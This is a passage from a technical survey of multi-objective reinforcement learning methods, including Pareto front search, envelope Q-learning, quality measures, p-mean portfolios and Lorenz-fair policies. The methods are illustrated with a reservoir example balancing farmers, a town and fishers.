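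Testing only the corner weights is enough. The true best score is a convex function of the weights, and the current surface is linear on each piece, so the gap between them is convex on each piece and largest at a corner. If no corner weight yields an improvement, no other weights can. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses this fact to prove that a closely related search returns a complete convex coverage set. That search must end because finitely many deterministic policies can produce only finitely many corner weights. The proof assumes that every single-objective solution is exact.

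### Moving from corner to corner

Optimistic linear support returns the corners of the Pareto front. With two objectives, the designer can get the whole front by joining neighbouring corners with straight lines. With three or more, the designer must also work out which corners share a face and which faces are undominated. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds the faces as well as the corners.

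It relies on the fact that two corners joined by an edge of the attainable set almost surely belong to policies that differ in only one state. "Almost surely" means that exceptions would have probability zero if the transition probabilities and rewards were drawn at random. Exceptions can still occur in a hand-built model. For example, if two separate gate decisions trade harvest for town water at exactly the same rate, they can form one straight edge whose end policies differ in two states.

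A deterministic policy with $S$ states and $A$ actions has $S(A-1)$ neighbours that differ from it in one state. With 8 states and 7 actions, that is 48 neighbours to check, out of 5.8 million deterministic policies. Checking them is sufficient because, for any fixed weights, a policy is optimal if no change in a single state raises its score. Ordinary policy improvement works for the same reason. This depends on the algorithm's main assumption, that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Otherwise, an improvement in a state that the policy never reaches would not change the return. The algorithm also assumes finitely many states and actions, discounted returns and a fully known model.

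The search finds a first corner by solving one single-objective problem with arbitrary positive weights. In the reservoir example, equal weights give P. The search then evaluates P's neighbours, which are the other four plans because the model has only one state, and discards T because S dominates it. Next it builds the solid with corners P, Q, R and S and examines the three faces that meet at P. Each face has an outward direction, which is a list of weights under which all points on the face tie for the highest score in that solid.

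| Face | Outward direction | Undominated? |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, S | (16, 18, 19) | Yes |
| P, Q, R | (0, 0, −1) | No |
| P, R, S | (−4, −8, −3) | No |

By the supporting-weights theorem, a face lies on the front if every entry of its outward direction is positive. Triangle PQS meets this condition, so it lies on the front. The search adds Q and S to its queue, repeats the procedure from each, finds the same triangle and stops without ever adding R.

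The reservoir's front is therefore the triangle PQS, including its edges and interior. Every point in the triangle maximises the weighted sum with weights (16, 18, 19), so nothing dominates it. The operator can improve on R, T or any lottery that includes either by replacing R or T with an option that dominates it, so no point outside the triangle is on the front.

When a face fails the test, the algorithm also checks its edges, because an edge can be undominated even when neither of the faces it joins is. Take four plans worth (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The front is the line segment between the first two plans. The two faces that meet there have outward directions (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −2), and neither direction is positive in every component. But adding three times the first direction to the second gives (1, 1, 1), which is positive in every component, so the edge is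 undominated. The algorithm uses a small linear program to look for such a combination.

Edges between undominated corners also need the test, because they can contain dominated points. For example, suppose a problem has one state and three actions worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.9). All three actions are undominated, but the midpoint between the first two is (0.5, 0.5), which is worse for both stakeholders than (0.9, 0.9). This contradicts Luo and Pappas, who prove similar results for long-run average costs and state that an edge between undominated corners always lies on the front.

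### Speed and size

Li and colleagues compared their neighbour search with a brute-force method that evaluates every deterministic policy, using three objectives, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions. The search always found every face of the true front, while the brute-force method's running time grew exponentially with the number of actions. They then compared the search with optimistic linear support at finding only the corners, with four objectives and again 5 or 8 states. Both methods were quick on the smallest problems, but optimistic linear support took much longer with slightly more states and actions. The neighbour search was also faster on every size of a grid-navigation task with random rewards.

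Li and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to their method solving a single-objective problem only once, but their own operation counts make this doubtful. Solving a single-objective problem takes on the order of $S^4A + S^3A^2$ steps. Evaluating one policy takes about $S^3$ steps per objective, so evaluating the roughly $SA$ neighbours of a corner takes about $S^4A$, which is usually comparable to solving a single-objective problem again. The saving more likely comes from the geometry, because optimistic linear support compares each new policy with all those found so far, while the neighbour search builds only a small solid around one corner.

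Both methods take longer as the front gains corners. In tests with three objectives, 10 to 50 states and 10 to 20 actions, Li and colleagues found that the number of corners grew roughly in proportion to $S^3A$. At $S^4A$ steps per corner, doubling the number of states multiplies the total work by about 128. Special structure can greatly reduce this work. In the sensor problem of Luo and Pappas, every corner is a policy that transmits once a certain time has passed since the last update, so each corner has only two neighbours to check. A dam rarely has such a simple structure. A model with 100 lake levels and 365 dates has 36,500 states, and with five gate settings each corner of its front would have 146,000 neighbours.

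## Learning a set of policies by trial and error

The exact methods require the probability of each change in the lake. If the operator lacks those probabilities, or the model is too large to solve, the system has to act, usually in a simulator, and record what each stakeholder receives. Each return is then an estimate that chance can distort. The system must also try actions that look poor so far, since some of them may lead to good results. Running enough trials often takes more resources than any other part of the process.

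The standard method for a single reward is Q-learning. It stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the system receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

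With several stakeholders, the maximum has no clear meaning. If the vectors available in the next state are (10, 1, 4) and (1, 9, 4), neither is larger. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle this.

### Storing sets of vectors

Pareto Q-learning keeps both vectors. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, store a set of value vectors for each state and action. The obvious way to update such a set is to move each vector towards its counterpart in the next state. But the sets change during learning, as new undominated vectors appear and old ones become dominated, so the counterparts get lost. Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid the matching by storing the average immediate reward $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$ separately from the set $N(s,a)$ of undominated future returns. After the $n$-th trial of action $a$ in state $s$,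 the algorithm makes two updates:

$$N(s,a) \leftarrow \mathrm{ND}\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) \leftarrow \bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) + \frac{\mathbf{r} - \bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)}{n}$$

Here $\mathrm{ND}$ removes dominated vectors. The algorithm calculates the full set whenever it needs it:

$$Q(s,a) = \{\, \bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) + \gamma \mathbf{v} \;:\; \mathbf{v} \in N(s,a) \,\}$$

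Suppose a season at the reservoir has two steps and $\gamma = 1$. Storing water in winter gives a reward of (1, 0, 1), and the five possible gate settings in spring give (9, 1, 3), (0, 9, 3), (3, 4, 3), (2, 3, 7) and (1, 2, 6). The algorithm drops the fifth because the fourth dominates it. Adding the winter reward to the other four gives P, Q, R and S. R survives because the filter uses dominance and no weights.

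To carry out R, the system subtracts the winter reward of (1, 0, 1) from the target of (4, 4, 4) and picks the spring setting that gives the remaining (3, 4, 3). It has to track this remainder because picking any undominated action in each state can produce a plan that is dominated overall.

Random outcomes make the sets much larger. If the winter can end at several lake levels, the algorithm keeps a set for each level and combines the sets, weighting each by how often its level has occurred. Each combination takes one vector from every level's set, so four vectors at each of ten levels give $4^{10}$ combinations, about a million, before the filter removes any. Van Moffaert and Nowé also give no formal proof that the method converges, although they argue that it does from an earlier result for known environments.

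The 2014 tests of Pareto Q-learning included Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid in which a submarine can fetch a nearby treasure or a more valuable one further away. It has ten undominated policies, and weighted sums cannot select the eight in the middle. Ten evenly spaced weightings found only the two at the ends, which collect a treasure worth 1 after one step and one worth 124 after 19 steps. Pareto Q-learning found all ten when it chose at random among undominated actions. Favouring actions with large or high-scoring sets worked slightly less well, because the system then explored some regions too little.

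### One network for every trade-off

A table of sets is impractical when the state is a video image or a list of sensor readings. A neural network can handle many states, and it can also represent many policies if it takes the desired trade-off as an extra input.

In envelope Q-learning, that input is a list of weights. The network of Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, takes a state and weights $\mathbf{w}$ and estimates a value vector for each action. Training moves the estimate for $(s, a, \mathbf{w})$ towards the target

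$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \ \mathbf{w}^{\top} \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}')$$

Earlier methods searched only over the actions $a'$. Also searching over other weights $\mathbf{w}'$ lets a discovery made for one stakeholder help another. Suppose the network learned about S while practising with weights that favour the town, but still predicts P when given the fishers' weights. The update for the fishers compares the two predictions under the fishers' weights and uses S.

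Envelope Q-learning draws random weights for each training episode and stores what happens. Because the stored rewards are vectors, it can score the same step again under many other weights without another trial, so it scalarizes thousands of times instead of once. The user can choose the weights after training, but only gets policies from the convex coverage set, so more training would never produce R.

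The 2019 tests could not reveal this limit. One used a tree with 64 end points, each giving a different mix of six nutrients, and every end point was best for some weights. Yang and colleagues also altered Deep Sea Treasure so that weighted sums could reach the whole front. On the tree, Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding the end points, against 0.914 for the best earlier method. In a version of Super Mario with five rewards, its average utility was 321 against 163, though its standard deviation was 147.

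Weights also depend on the units of each return. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, avoid this by combining the stakeholders' preferred changes in behaviour instead of their returns. At each update, the algorithm works out how the policy should change for each objective alone, then fits one new policy to all of these changes. The designer limits how much each objective can change the policy, and running the algorithm repeatedly with different limits traces out the front. The limits still determine whose interests count for more, but doubling all of the town's returns, for example, no longer increases its influence.

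Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, train a network to classify actions, with the desired returns as an input. If the system once took action $a$ in state $s$ and collected return $\mathbf{R}$ over the remaining $h$ steps, then $a$ is the correct label for the input $(s, h, \mathbf{R})$. Every past episode, good or bad, is therefore a valid example of how to obtain its return.

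To find better policies, the algorithm picks an undominated return from its records, raises one entry slightly, and runs the network with the raised return as its request. It subtracts each reward from the request during the episode. It also deletes records that are far from the front or crowded together, so that the training data stay varied. The reservoir's operator could ask such a network for (4, 4, 4), so R is attainable.

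This approach works poorly when returns depend on luck. Suppose the gate settings for P once gave the town 9 instead of 1 because of an unusually wet spring. The records would then contain (10, 9, 4), which dominates both P and Q, and the algorithm would keep targeting a return that the operator cannot count on. The method suits environments in which the same actions always have the same results.

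### Dividing the front into regions

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation learns one policy at a time and tracks where undiscovered ones could still lie. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) designed it to work for deterministic policies even when the environment involves chance. For the reservoir without lotteries, it would run as follows.

1. Train a policy for each stakeholder alone, which gives P, Q and S. The best returns, (10, 9, 8), form the top corner of a box, and a lower limit on all returns, here (0, 0, 0), forms the bottom corner.
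2. Discard the part of the box that P, Q or S dominates. The inner corners of the discarded part become reference points: (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0), (3, 0, 4) and (0, 3, 4).
3. Give one reference point to the oracle, a training routine that looks for an undominated policy that beats the point on every objective. For (3, 1, 0), only R qualifies.
4. If the oracle succeeds, discard everything the new policy dominates, and also everything that beats it on all objectives, since the oracle would not have returned R if such a policy existed. If the oracle fails, discard everything that beats the reference point.
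5. Calculate the new corners and repeat until the possible error is small enough.

After the search finds R, the reference points are (4, 1, 0), (1, 4, 0), (3, 0, 4) and (0, 3, 4). The oracle fails at all four, and the search ends with the complete set P, Q, R and S.

The remaining region also gives a bound on the error at every stage. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be its upper corners, $\mathcal{V}$ the value vectors found so far, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ the largest difference on any objective. No undominated vector is further from the nearest known one than

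$$\max_{\mathbf{u} \in \mathcal{U}} \ \min_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{V}} \ \|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}\|_\infty$$

At the start, the only upper corner is (10, 9, 8) and S is the nearest known plan, so the bound is 7. Finding R lowers the bound to 6. The operator can calculate the bound without knowing the true front, which few of the methods here allow.

In the experiments, the oracle trains a policy to maximise a version of the Tchebycheff formula:

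$$\min_j \lambda_j (V_j - r_j) + \rho \sum_j \lambda_j (V_j - r_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the reference point, $\lambda_j$ is 1 divided by the width of the box on objective $j$, and $\rho$ is small. At (3, 1, 0) the smallest scaled margin is 0.1 for R, zero for P and S, and negative for Q. This method also scalarizes, once for each reference point. It can find R because a large margin for one stakeholder barely offsets a small margin for another.

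The bottom corner should lie slightly below the worst returns, since the oracle looks for strict improvements. If the search had started from the reservoir's actual minimums, (1, 1, 4), it would have missed R, which gives the fishers exactly 4. The guarantee assumes an exact oracle, but a neural network may fail to find a policy that exists, and the algorithm then discards a region it should have kept. Röpke and colleagues added a correction step, but it applies only if a later policy contradicts the earlier result.

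They compared the method with other methods on three tasks, with five runs each. The figures below are the average largest gap, which is the distance from the worst-covered undominated vector to the nearest vector found, so lower is better. PPO, A2C and DQN are standard learning algorithms that served as oracles, and GPI-LS searches over corner weights.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | Reacher (4) |
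|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| Same, A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| Same, DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The two methods at the bottom rely on weighted sums. They do badly on Deep Sea Treasure, as expected, and best on Minecart, whose designers gave it a front that weighted sums can reach. On Reacher, the choice of oracle matters more than the choice of method, since the DQN version's gap is five times as large as the A2C version's. Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation tends to need more trials because it learns one policy per round, while the other methods learn many at once.

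### What the quality measures hide

Researchers usually reduce a learned front to one or two numbers, and a bad front can score well on any of them. At the reservoir, one run might miss Q and another might miss R, again without lotteries.

| Plans found | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Largest gap | Abandoned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | 144 | 6.58 | 0 | 0% |
| P, R, S | 124 | 5.88 | 5 | 30% |
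| P, Q, S | 124 | 6.58 | 4 | 0% |

Hypervolume, the most common measure, is the volume of the region between a chosen reference point, here (0, 0, 0), and the front. For a single plan, that volume is the product of its returns. For several plans, overlapping regions are counted once. Losing either Q or R reduces the hypervolume by 20 units, but losing Q also cuts the best return available to the town from 9 to 4.

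Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Measured from (1, 1, 1), P and Q add nothing, because each gives someone exactly 1. A distant reference point instead exaggerates the ends of the front. In Reymond and colleagues' tests on Deep Sea Treasure, one competing method found only the two end policies even in its best run, yet its average hypervolume was 98% of that of Pareto Conditioned Networks, which recovered all ten policies. The difference was clearer in the largest gap, which was 0.667 for the competing method and 0.039 for Pareto Conditioned Networks.

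Expected utility is the average weighted sum that the learned policies achieve over randomly drawn weights. It falls if Q is lost but not if R is lost, because no weights select R. Like any weighted sum, it also depends on the units.

The largest gap measures only the worst case, so one missing policy can give an otherwise perfect front a bad score. It can also count a gain as a gap. Without R, the nearest plan is S, at a distance of 4, but that 4 is the fishers' gain, and nobody loses more than 1. Researchers need the true front to calculate the measure. When they don't have it, they often use the pooled results of all the methods they tested instead, as Röpke and colleagues did for a related measure. They then can't detect a region that every method missed.

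The last column follows *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) and gives the share of possible weights under which the learned set achieves less than 90% of what a baseline set achieves. This shows how many trade-offs the system serves badly, but not which stakeholders want those trade-offs. A simple addition is to list each stakeholder's best available return next to these scores.

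### Results from 2026

Recent tests mostly use simulated robots that must balance speed against energy use. In *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL*, Zhao, Che and colleagues (2026) start with the best policy for one objective and move along the Pareto front. They train the policy for a few episodes in a direction that improves all the other objectives at the first one's expense, then for more episodes in a direction that improves all the objectives. They save the result and repeat. Most competing methods instead maintain a large population of policies and keep selecting the most promising ones for further training.

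On a walking robot, the best version reached a hypervolume of 20.4 million after 11.2 million interactions. The best competing method reached 13.1 million after 41.9 million interactions. The average reduction in interactions across six robot tasks was 78%.

Much of the gain in hypervolume comes from the method's newer learning algorithm. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the one the rival methods used, hypervolume was within about 6% of the best rival's on five tasks and less than half the best rival's on the sixth, a four-legged robot. The method still needed about 66% fewer interactions. Tracking therefore seems to reduce interactions, but the evidence that it finds better fronts is weaker.

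Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring policies on the front are, so even a short front can score well if its policies are close together. In the same tests, the method with the lowest (best) sparsity on a simulated cheetah also had the lowest (worst) hypervolume.

### Signs of a poor front

Large gaps between neighbouring policies are the easiest sign to spot that the set may be missing some. A gap can also exist because no policy can achieve the trade-offs in it, so the practical test is to try training new policies there. Zhao and colleagues did this for the six largest gaps on the walking robot and raised the hypervolume from 1.95 to 2.20. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) similarly continues training the policies around each gap.

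An algorithm can save trials by relabelling each episode, replacing the weights it was supposed to follow with weights that match what it achieved. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this increased hypervolume on most of six robot tasks. Bonin and colleagues tried relabelling with four algorithms, in 36 combinations of algorithm and task. It made results worse in 19 and better in one. Their test is broader and includes the algorithm from the earlier study.

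Their explanation is that relabelling narrows what the system practises. When a hopping robot falls after a few steps, relabelling treats its brief shuffle as the trade-off someone wanted. After many such episodes the training weights cluster in one corner. Negative returns create a further problem, because the usual formula replaces them with zero. If the reservoir's designer scored the town by minus the number of days with restrictions, the relabelled data would never give the town any weight. Blending one part achieved weights with three parts requested weights repaired 16 of the 19 harmed cases and cut the share of abandoned weights from 69% to 6%.

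A front can also look complete while its policies fail to deliver the trade-offs users request. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on recorded robot behaviour and withheld 30% of the data to leave gaps in the trade-offs it covered. They measured both hypervolume and how well the direction of the delivered returns matched the requested direction, using an alignment score from 0 to 1 where 0.5 corresponds to a right angle. On one hopping task, extra training on the best recordings raised hypervolume from 2.01 to 2.08 but lowered alignment from 0.92 to 0.56. The policies were slightly better as a set, but the user had much less control over which one the network produced. On most other tasks, alignment stayed above 0.9.

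The operator can check the promised returns by running every policy on new episodes and comparing the average returns with them. The episodes need to be new because filtering for undominated policies favours those whose returns were overestimated by chance. If each estimate can be wrong by 1, T can appear to give (3, 3, 8) and S only (2, 2, 7), and the filter then discards S, even though it is the better plan.

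Results can also vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting values and the random choices during training. In the Deep Sea Treasure test by Röpke and colleagues, envelope Q-learning had an average gap of 28.6 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 46.8. Published plots can hide this variation. Zhao and colleagues plot the best seed for each algorithm, and the study of hindsight preference replay plots the undominated points from all seeds together, which may form a front that no single run produced. Pooling is reasonable if the operator saves the policies, tests them again and counts the resources used by every run. With only one run, the seed may determine whether the town ever sees plan Q.

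## Keeping the set small when there are many stakeholders

Without lotteries, the reservoir has four undominated plans, few enough for the farmers, the town and the fishers to discuss in one meeting. With ten or twenty stakeholders, the set can become too large to learn. In *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Sung (2025) note that it is uncertain how well most existing algorithms work with more than the usual two to four objectives. Even a set that the designer can compute may be too large for people to use. In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, Zeng (2025) gives this difficulty as a reason to ask users for their preferences during training.

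### Why the set grows

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, which trains one policy per round, has a known worst case. Suppose the operator divides each stakeholder's range of returns into $k$ steps and accepts an error of one step. With $d$ stakeholders, Röpke and colleagues prove that the method needs at most

$$k^d - (k-1)^d$$

rounds. The formula takes the number of cells in a $d$-dimensional grid and subtracts the cells of a grid one step smaller in every direction. This leaves a layer one cell thick, and in the worst case the front fills that layer. The middle column below gives the result for $k = 10$.

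| Stakeholders | Worst-case rounds | Undominated among 1,000 random policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 7 |
| 3 | 271 | 29 |
| 5 | 40,951 | 157 |
| 10 | about 6.5 billion | 765 |

At one minute per round, 6.5 billion rounds would take more than 12,000 years. Real fronts are usually much smaller than the worst case, but they also grow quickly with the number of stakeholders, because one policy dominates another only if it leaves no stakeholder worse off. The last column shows the average number of undominated policies when every return is an independent random number. With three stakeholders, one random policy beats another for all of them with probability 1/8. With twenty, the probability is about one in a million, and on average at least 999 of the 1,000 policies are undominated.

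Real stakeholders' interests are related, and the size of the set depends on how. A second farming district that wants water at the same time as the first adds almost nothing to the set, but directly opposed interests can make it huge with only two stakeholders. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which each decision awards a prize to one of two parties and the prizes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every possible division has the same total value, so none dominates another, and ten decisions produce 1,024 undominated policies.

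Some evidence suggests that learning itself can cope with more objectives. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports fairly stable performance with up to 20 objectives on a simple allocation task, in which each objective depended on its own product and more resources always helped. Finding the true front would have taken too much computation, so the benchmark measured the share of available resources that the policies used. This measure ignores how the resources are divided, so a reservoir policy that gave all the water to the farmers could get a perfect score.

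Park and Sung instead shorten the list of rewards. Their method compresses the rewards during training while preserving Pareto-optimality, and it outperformed other compression methods on a task with sixteen objectives. But a shorter list must merge or drop some of the original rewards, so compression, like clustering people, affects whose interests get separate attention.

### A few policies for many welfare functions

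Stakeholders may agree that the worst-off deserve some priority and disagree about how much. The generalized $p$-means cover that disagreement with one number, from the average at $p = 1$ to the smallest entry at $p = -\infty$. Kim and colleagues look for a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every $p$ in that range. A portfolio $\Pi'$ has approximation factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, if

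$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi'} f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}, p) \ \ge\ \alpha \max_{\pi \in \Pi} f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}, p) \quad \text{for every } p \in [-\infty, 1],$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all available policies. For the reservoir without lotteries, plan S alone has a factor of 0.75. Its worst case is the smallest-entry rule, under which it scores 3 and R scores 4. R and S together reach 0.93.

The algorithm moves from low $p$ to high $p$ and adds a new policy whenever it can no longer guarantee that the last policy it added is good enough.

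1. Start at $p_0 = -\ln N / \ln(1/\alpha)$, where $N$ is the number of stakeholders. Below $p_0$, the $p$-mean is so close to the smallest entry that the best policy for $p_0$ is good enough.
2. Find the best policy for the current $p$ and add it to the portfolio.
3. Begin a line search with $a$ at the current $p$ and $b = 1$. If the policy's score at $a$ is at least $\alpha$ times the best possible score at $b$, accept $b$ as the next $p$. A policy's $p$-mean never falls as $p$ rises, so the policy is also good enough everywhere between $a$ and $b$.
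4. Otherwise, find the best possible score at the midpoint of $a$ and $b$. If the policy's score at $a$ is at least $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times that score, move $a$ up to the midpoint. If it isn't, move $b$ down to the midpoint. Repeat the test in step 3.
5. Return to step 2 with the new $p$, and stop when $p$ reaches 1.

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the reservoir search starts at $p = -10.4$ and adds R. The line search accepts R up to $p \approx 0.29$, then S up to $p \approx 0.82$, and P covers the rest. R and S would have been enough, but the search also adds P because its test is conservative: it compares a policy's score at one end of an interval with the best score at the other end.

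The same test limits the size of the portfolio. Each line search that stops before $p = 1$ ends at a point where the best possible score is at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ times what it was at the start. Over the whole range, that score can grow by a factor of at most $\kappa$, the ratio between the largest and smallest reward that anyone can receive in one step. The number of policies $K$ therefore satisfies

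$$\frac{K-1}{2} \le \frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

With $\kappa = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, this allows 44 policies, regardless of the number of stakeholders. That number can still matter indirectly, because $\kappa$ depends on everyone's rewards. If even one person sometimes receives almost nothing, $\kappa$ becomes very large, and the theorem doesn't allow rewards of zero.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems. In a simulated disaster, an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods and can choose from 10,000 policies. In a simulated taxi task, one driver serves four routes. The health-call problem uses real data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages about maternal and child health. Health workers can also phone a limited number of people each week, and the policy decides whom they call. The data cover 2,100 people over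 12 weeks, and the 200 candidate policies prioritise different social groups. The table gives the approximation factor that each portfolio actually achieved.

| Policies in portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | not reported |
| 7 | not reported | 1.000 | not reported |
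| 8 | not reported | not reported | 0.87 |
| 10 | not reported | not reported | 0.99 |

Seven health-call policies picked at random reached only 0.667, and seven that were each best for a random $p$ reached 0.953. In the first row, a single health-call policy comes within 8% of the best for every $p$, so the organisation has little reason to argue about $p$. The choice of $p$ matters more in the disaster problem.

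The guarantee is always relative to the best of the candidate policies, so a portfolio cannot make up for poor candidates. Learning errors also weaken the guarantee. The eight-policy taxi portfolio achieved 0.87 against a target of 0.9. The algorithm can also require a lot of computation when every optimisation means training a new policy. The seven-policy health portfolio took 69 optimisations. A version of the algorithm that repeatedly tests the interval that looks worst covered used only seven and reached 0.990.

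Portfolios stay small because using $p$-means leaves open only how much priority to give the worst-off. The $p$-means treat stakeholders as interchangeable, so (10, 1, 4) and (1, 10, 4) get the same score. They also require everyone's returns to be on a common scale, and with $p$ at most 1 they never favour a more unequal division of the same total. Plan Q never enters the reservoir portfolio because it resembles P with the farmers' and the town's returns swapped, but its highest return is 9 instead of 10.

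### Removing unequal policies

Lorenz dominance, a test that economists use to compare income distributions, removes policies without choosing a welfare function. The designer sorts a policy's returns from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(d)}$, and adds them up cumulatively:

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \left(v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)} + v_{(2)},\ \dots,\ v_{(1)} + \dots + v_{(d)}\right)$$

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if the running totals of its stakeholders' returns, added from lowest to highest, Pareto-dominate the other's. Moving some return from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, always counts as an improvement. For example, (5, 3) has running totals (3, 8), so it Lorenz-dominates (8, 0), which has running totals (0, 8).

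| Plan | Running totals | Result | Running totals if the town's numbers double | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 5, 15 | kept | 2, 6, 16 | removed |
| Q | 1, 5, 14 | removed | 1, 5, 23 | kept |
| R | 4, 8, 12 | kept | 4, 8, 16 | kept |
| S | 3, 6, 14 | kept | 3, 9, 17 | kept |
| T | 2, 4, 11 | removed | 2, 6, 13 | removed |

Unlike ordinary dominance, Lorenz dominance assumes that stakeholders are interchangeable and that their returns share a common scale. If the town reports its returns in half-weeks instead of weeks, the test removes the farmers' favourite plan and keeps the town's.

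It also keeps some very unequal policies. Michailidis and colleagues point out that (8, 0) stays in the set when compared with (3, 4), because their running totals are (0, 8) and (3, 7), and 8 is greater than 7. In the reservoir example, P stays because its total is high, although the town gets only 1.

Michailidis and colleagues make the test adjustable by replacing the running totals with the blend $\lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\mathbf{v})$, where $\sigma(\mathbf{v})$ is the sorted list of returns and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. Raising $\lambda$ lets more unequal policies through. They describe this as moving between Lorenz and Pareto dominance, but even $\lambda = 1$ may not restore the whole Pareto front, because the test then compares sorted returns. P's (1, 4, 10) still dominates Q's (1, 4, 9).

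The experiments involve planning a public transport line through Xi'an or Amsterdam, one map square at a time. The map squares are divided by average house price into two to ten equal groups, and each group's reward is the share of its travel demand that the line serves. In one example with three groups, the strict setting $\lambda = 0$ produced a line with rewards of (52, 61, 47), in ten-thousandths of demand. The looser setting $\lambda = 1$ allowed a line with rewards of (33, 63, 50), so the first group lost 19 units and the other two gained 5 between them.

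The learning method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks, adapts Pareto Conditioned Networks, which take the desired returns as an input. When its memory is full, it discards the episodes furthest from the Lorenz front instead of those furthest from the Pareto front. In the Xi'an experiment, the Pareto version kept fewer than ten policies with up to three groups and more than sixty with ten groups. The basic Lorenz version kept fewer than ten policies for every number of groups tested.

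The Pareto version did well on hypervolume when there were few groups, as expected, because it is designed to find the whole front. With more than four groups, the Lorenz version overtook it on hypervolume too. With more than seven, the Pareto version's score fell sharply, so its large set of sixty policies was a poor approximation of the front. Every method was trained for only 30,000 steps, so longer training might narrow the gap.

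Lorenz dominance doesn't guarantee a small set. In theory, the Lorenz front can also grow exponentially. With more than six groups, one variant of the method, which steers learning towards an equal division of the highest total found so far, kept almost as many policies as the Pareto version. Michailidis and colleagues recommend this variant to designers who want many fair alternatives. For those who want a short list when there are many groups, they recommend a variant that steers learning towards the average of the Lorenz front.

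### Learning a policy for each set of Gini weights

We can rewrite the generalised Gini function, which gives the lowest return the largest weight, using the running totals $L_1, \dots, L_d$ from the Lorenz test:

$$w_1 v_{(1)} + \dots + w_d v_{(d)} = (w_1 - w_2)L_1 + (w_2 - w_3)L_2 + \dots + w_d L_d$$

Because the weights decrease, no coefficient on the right is negative, and a policy that Lorenz-dominates another therefore never scores lower. With the earlier weights of 3, 2 and 1, every coefficient is 1, so R's score of 24 is 4 + 8 + 12.

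*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) puts this function into envelope Q-learning, which uses one network for many different weights. The basic version chooses the action with the best Gini score instead of the best weighted sum. A second version also counts what each party has received so far in the episode. Suppose two parties have received (10, 0), the weights are 0.8 for the worse-off party and 0.2 for the other, and the remaining actions yield (0, 10) or (5, 5). If only future rewards count, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2, so the basic version chooses (5, 5). If past rewards count too, the totals are (15, 5), which scores 7, and (10, 10), which scores 10, so the second version chooses (0, 10). A third version adds random action choices.

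The tests covered two endangered species, three resources on a small grid, and advertising for seven products. The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three tests, which is unsurprising because only they trained on that score. They did not produce smaller sets of undominated policies on average.

| Method | Species (2 objectives) | Resources (3) | Advertising (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 19.7 | 6.0 | 43.5 |
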